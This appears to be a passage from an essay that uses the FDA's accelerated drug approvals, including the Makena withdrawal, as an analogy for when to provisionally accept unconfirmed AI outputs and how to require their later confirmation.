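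Withdrawals did become faster, with the median time falling from 9.9 years for the earliest approvals in the study to 3.6 years for later ones. But many confirmatory trials ran late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals since 1992 still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and about a third of those 104 had missed their original completion date. A company that is already selling a drug has little reason to hurry, and patients who could ask for the drug have little reason to join a trial that may give them a placebo.

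Both problems affected Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, which the FDA approved in 2011. The confirmatory trial had already begun, but because American doctors were prescribing the drug, about three quarters of the women in the trial lived in other countries. The results came only in 2019 and showed that the drug did not reduce premature births or help the babies. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, the company contested it, and the approval ended in April 2023. In December 2022 Congress had authorised the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants an accelerated approval, and had simplified the procedure for withdrawal.

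Cancer patients with few other treatments may reasonably prefer this system to waiting. The drugs also start with much better odds than most AI outputs that break a well-tested law, because they have already been through laboratory work and early patient trials. In the study, 43% of the approvals went on to show a clear benefit. In the example, if the benefits and losses build up evenly over time, provisional use is better than waiting only when the chance of being right is above one third. An output with a 10% chance is well below that, as is nearly any output that contradicts a fundamental law and has passed no test.

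When the odds are good enough to accept an output before it is confirmed, the drug record suggests how to require confirmation. The test should have started, with its pass mark on record, before anyone uses the output. Someone other than the claimant should control the decision. The acceptance should also have an expiry date, so that it ends automatically if the test fails or is late. Makena's approval would then have ended by 2019, and the company would have had to argue for a new one while the drug was off the market.
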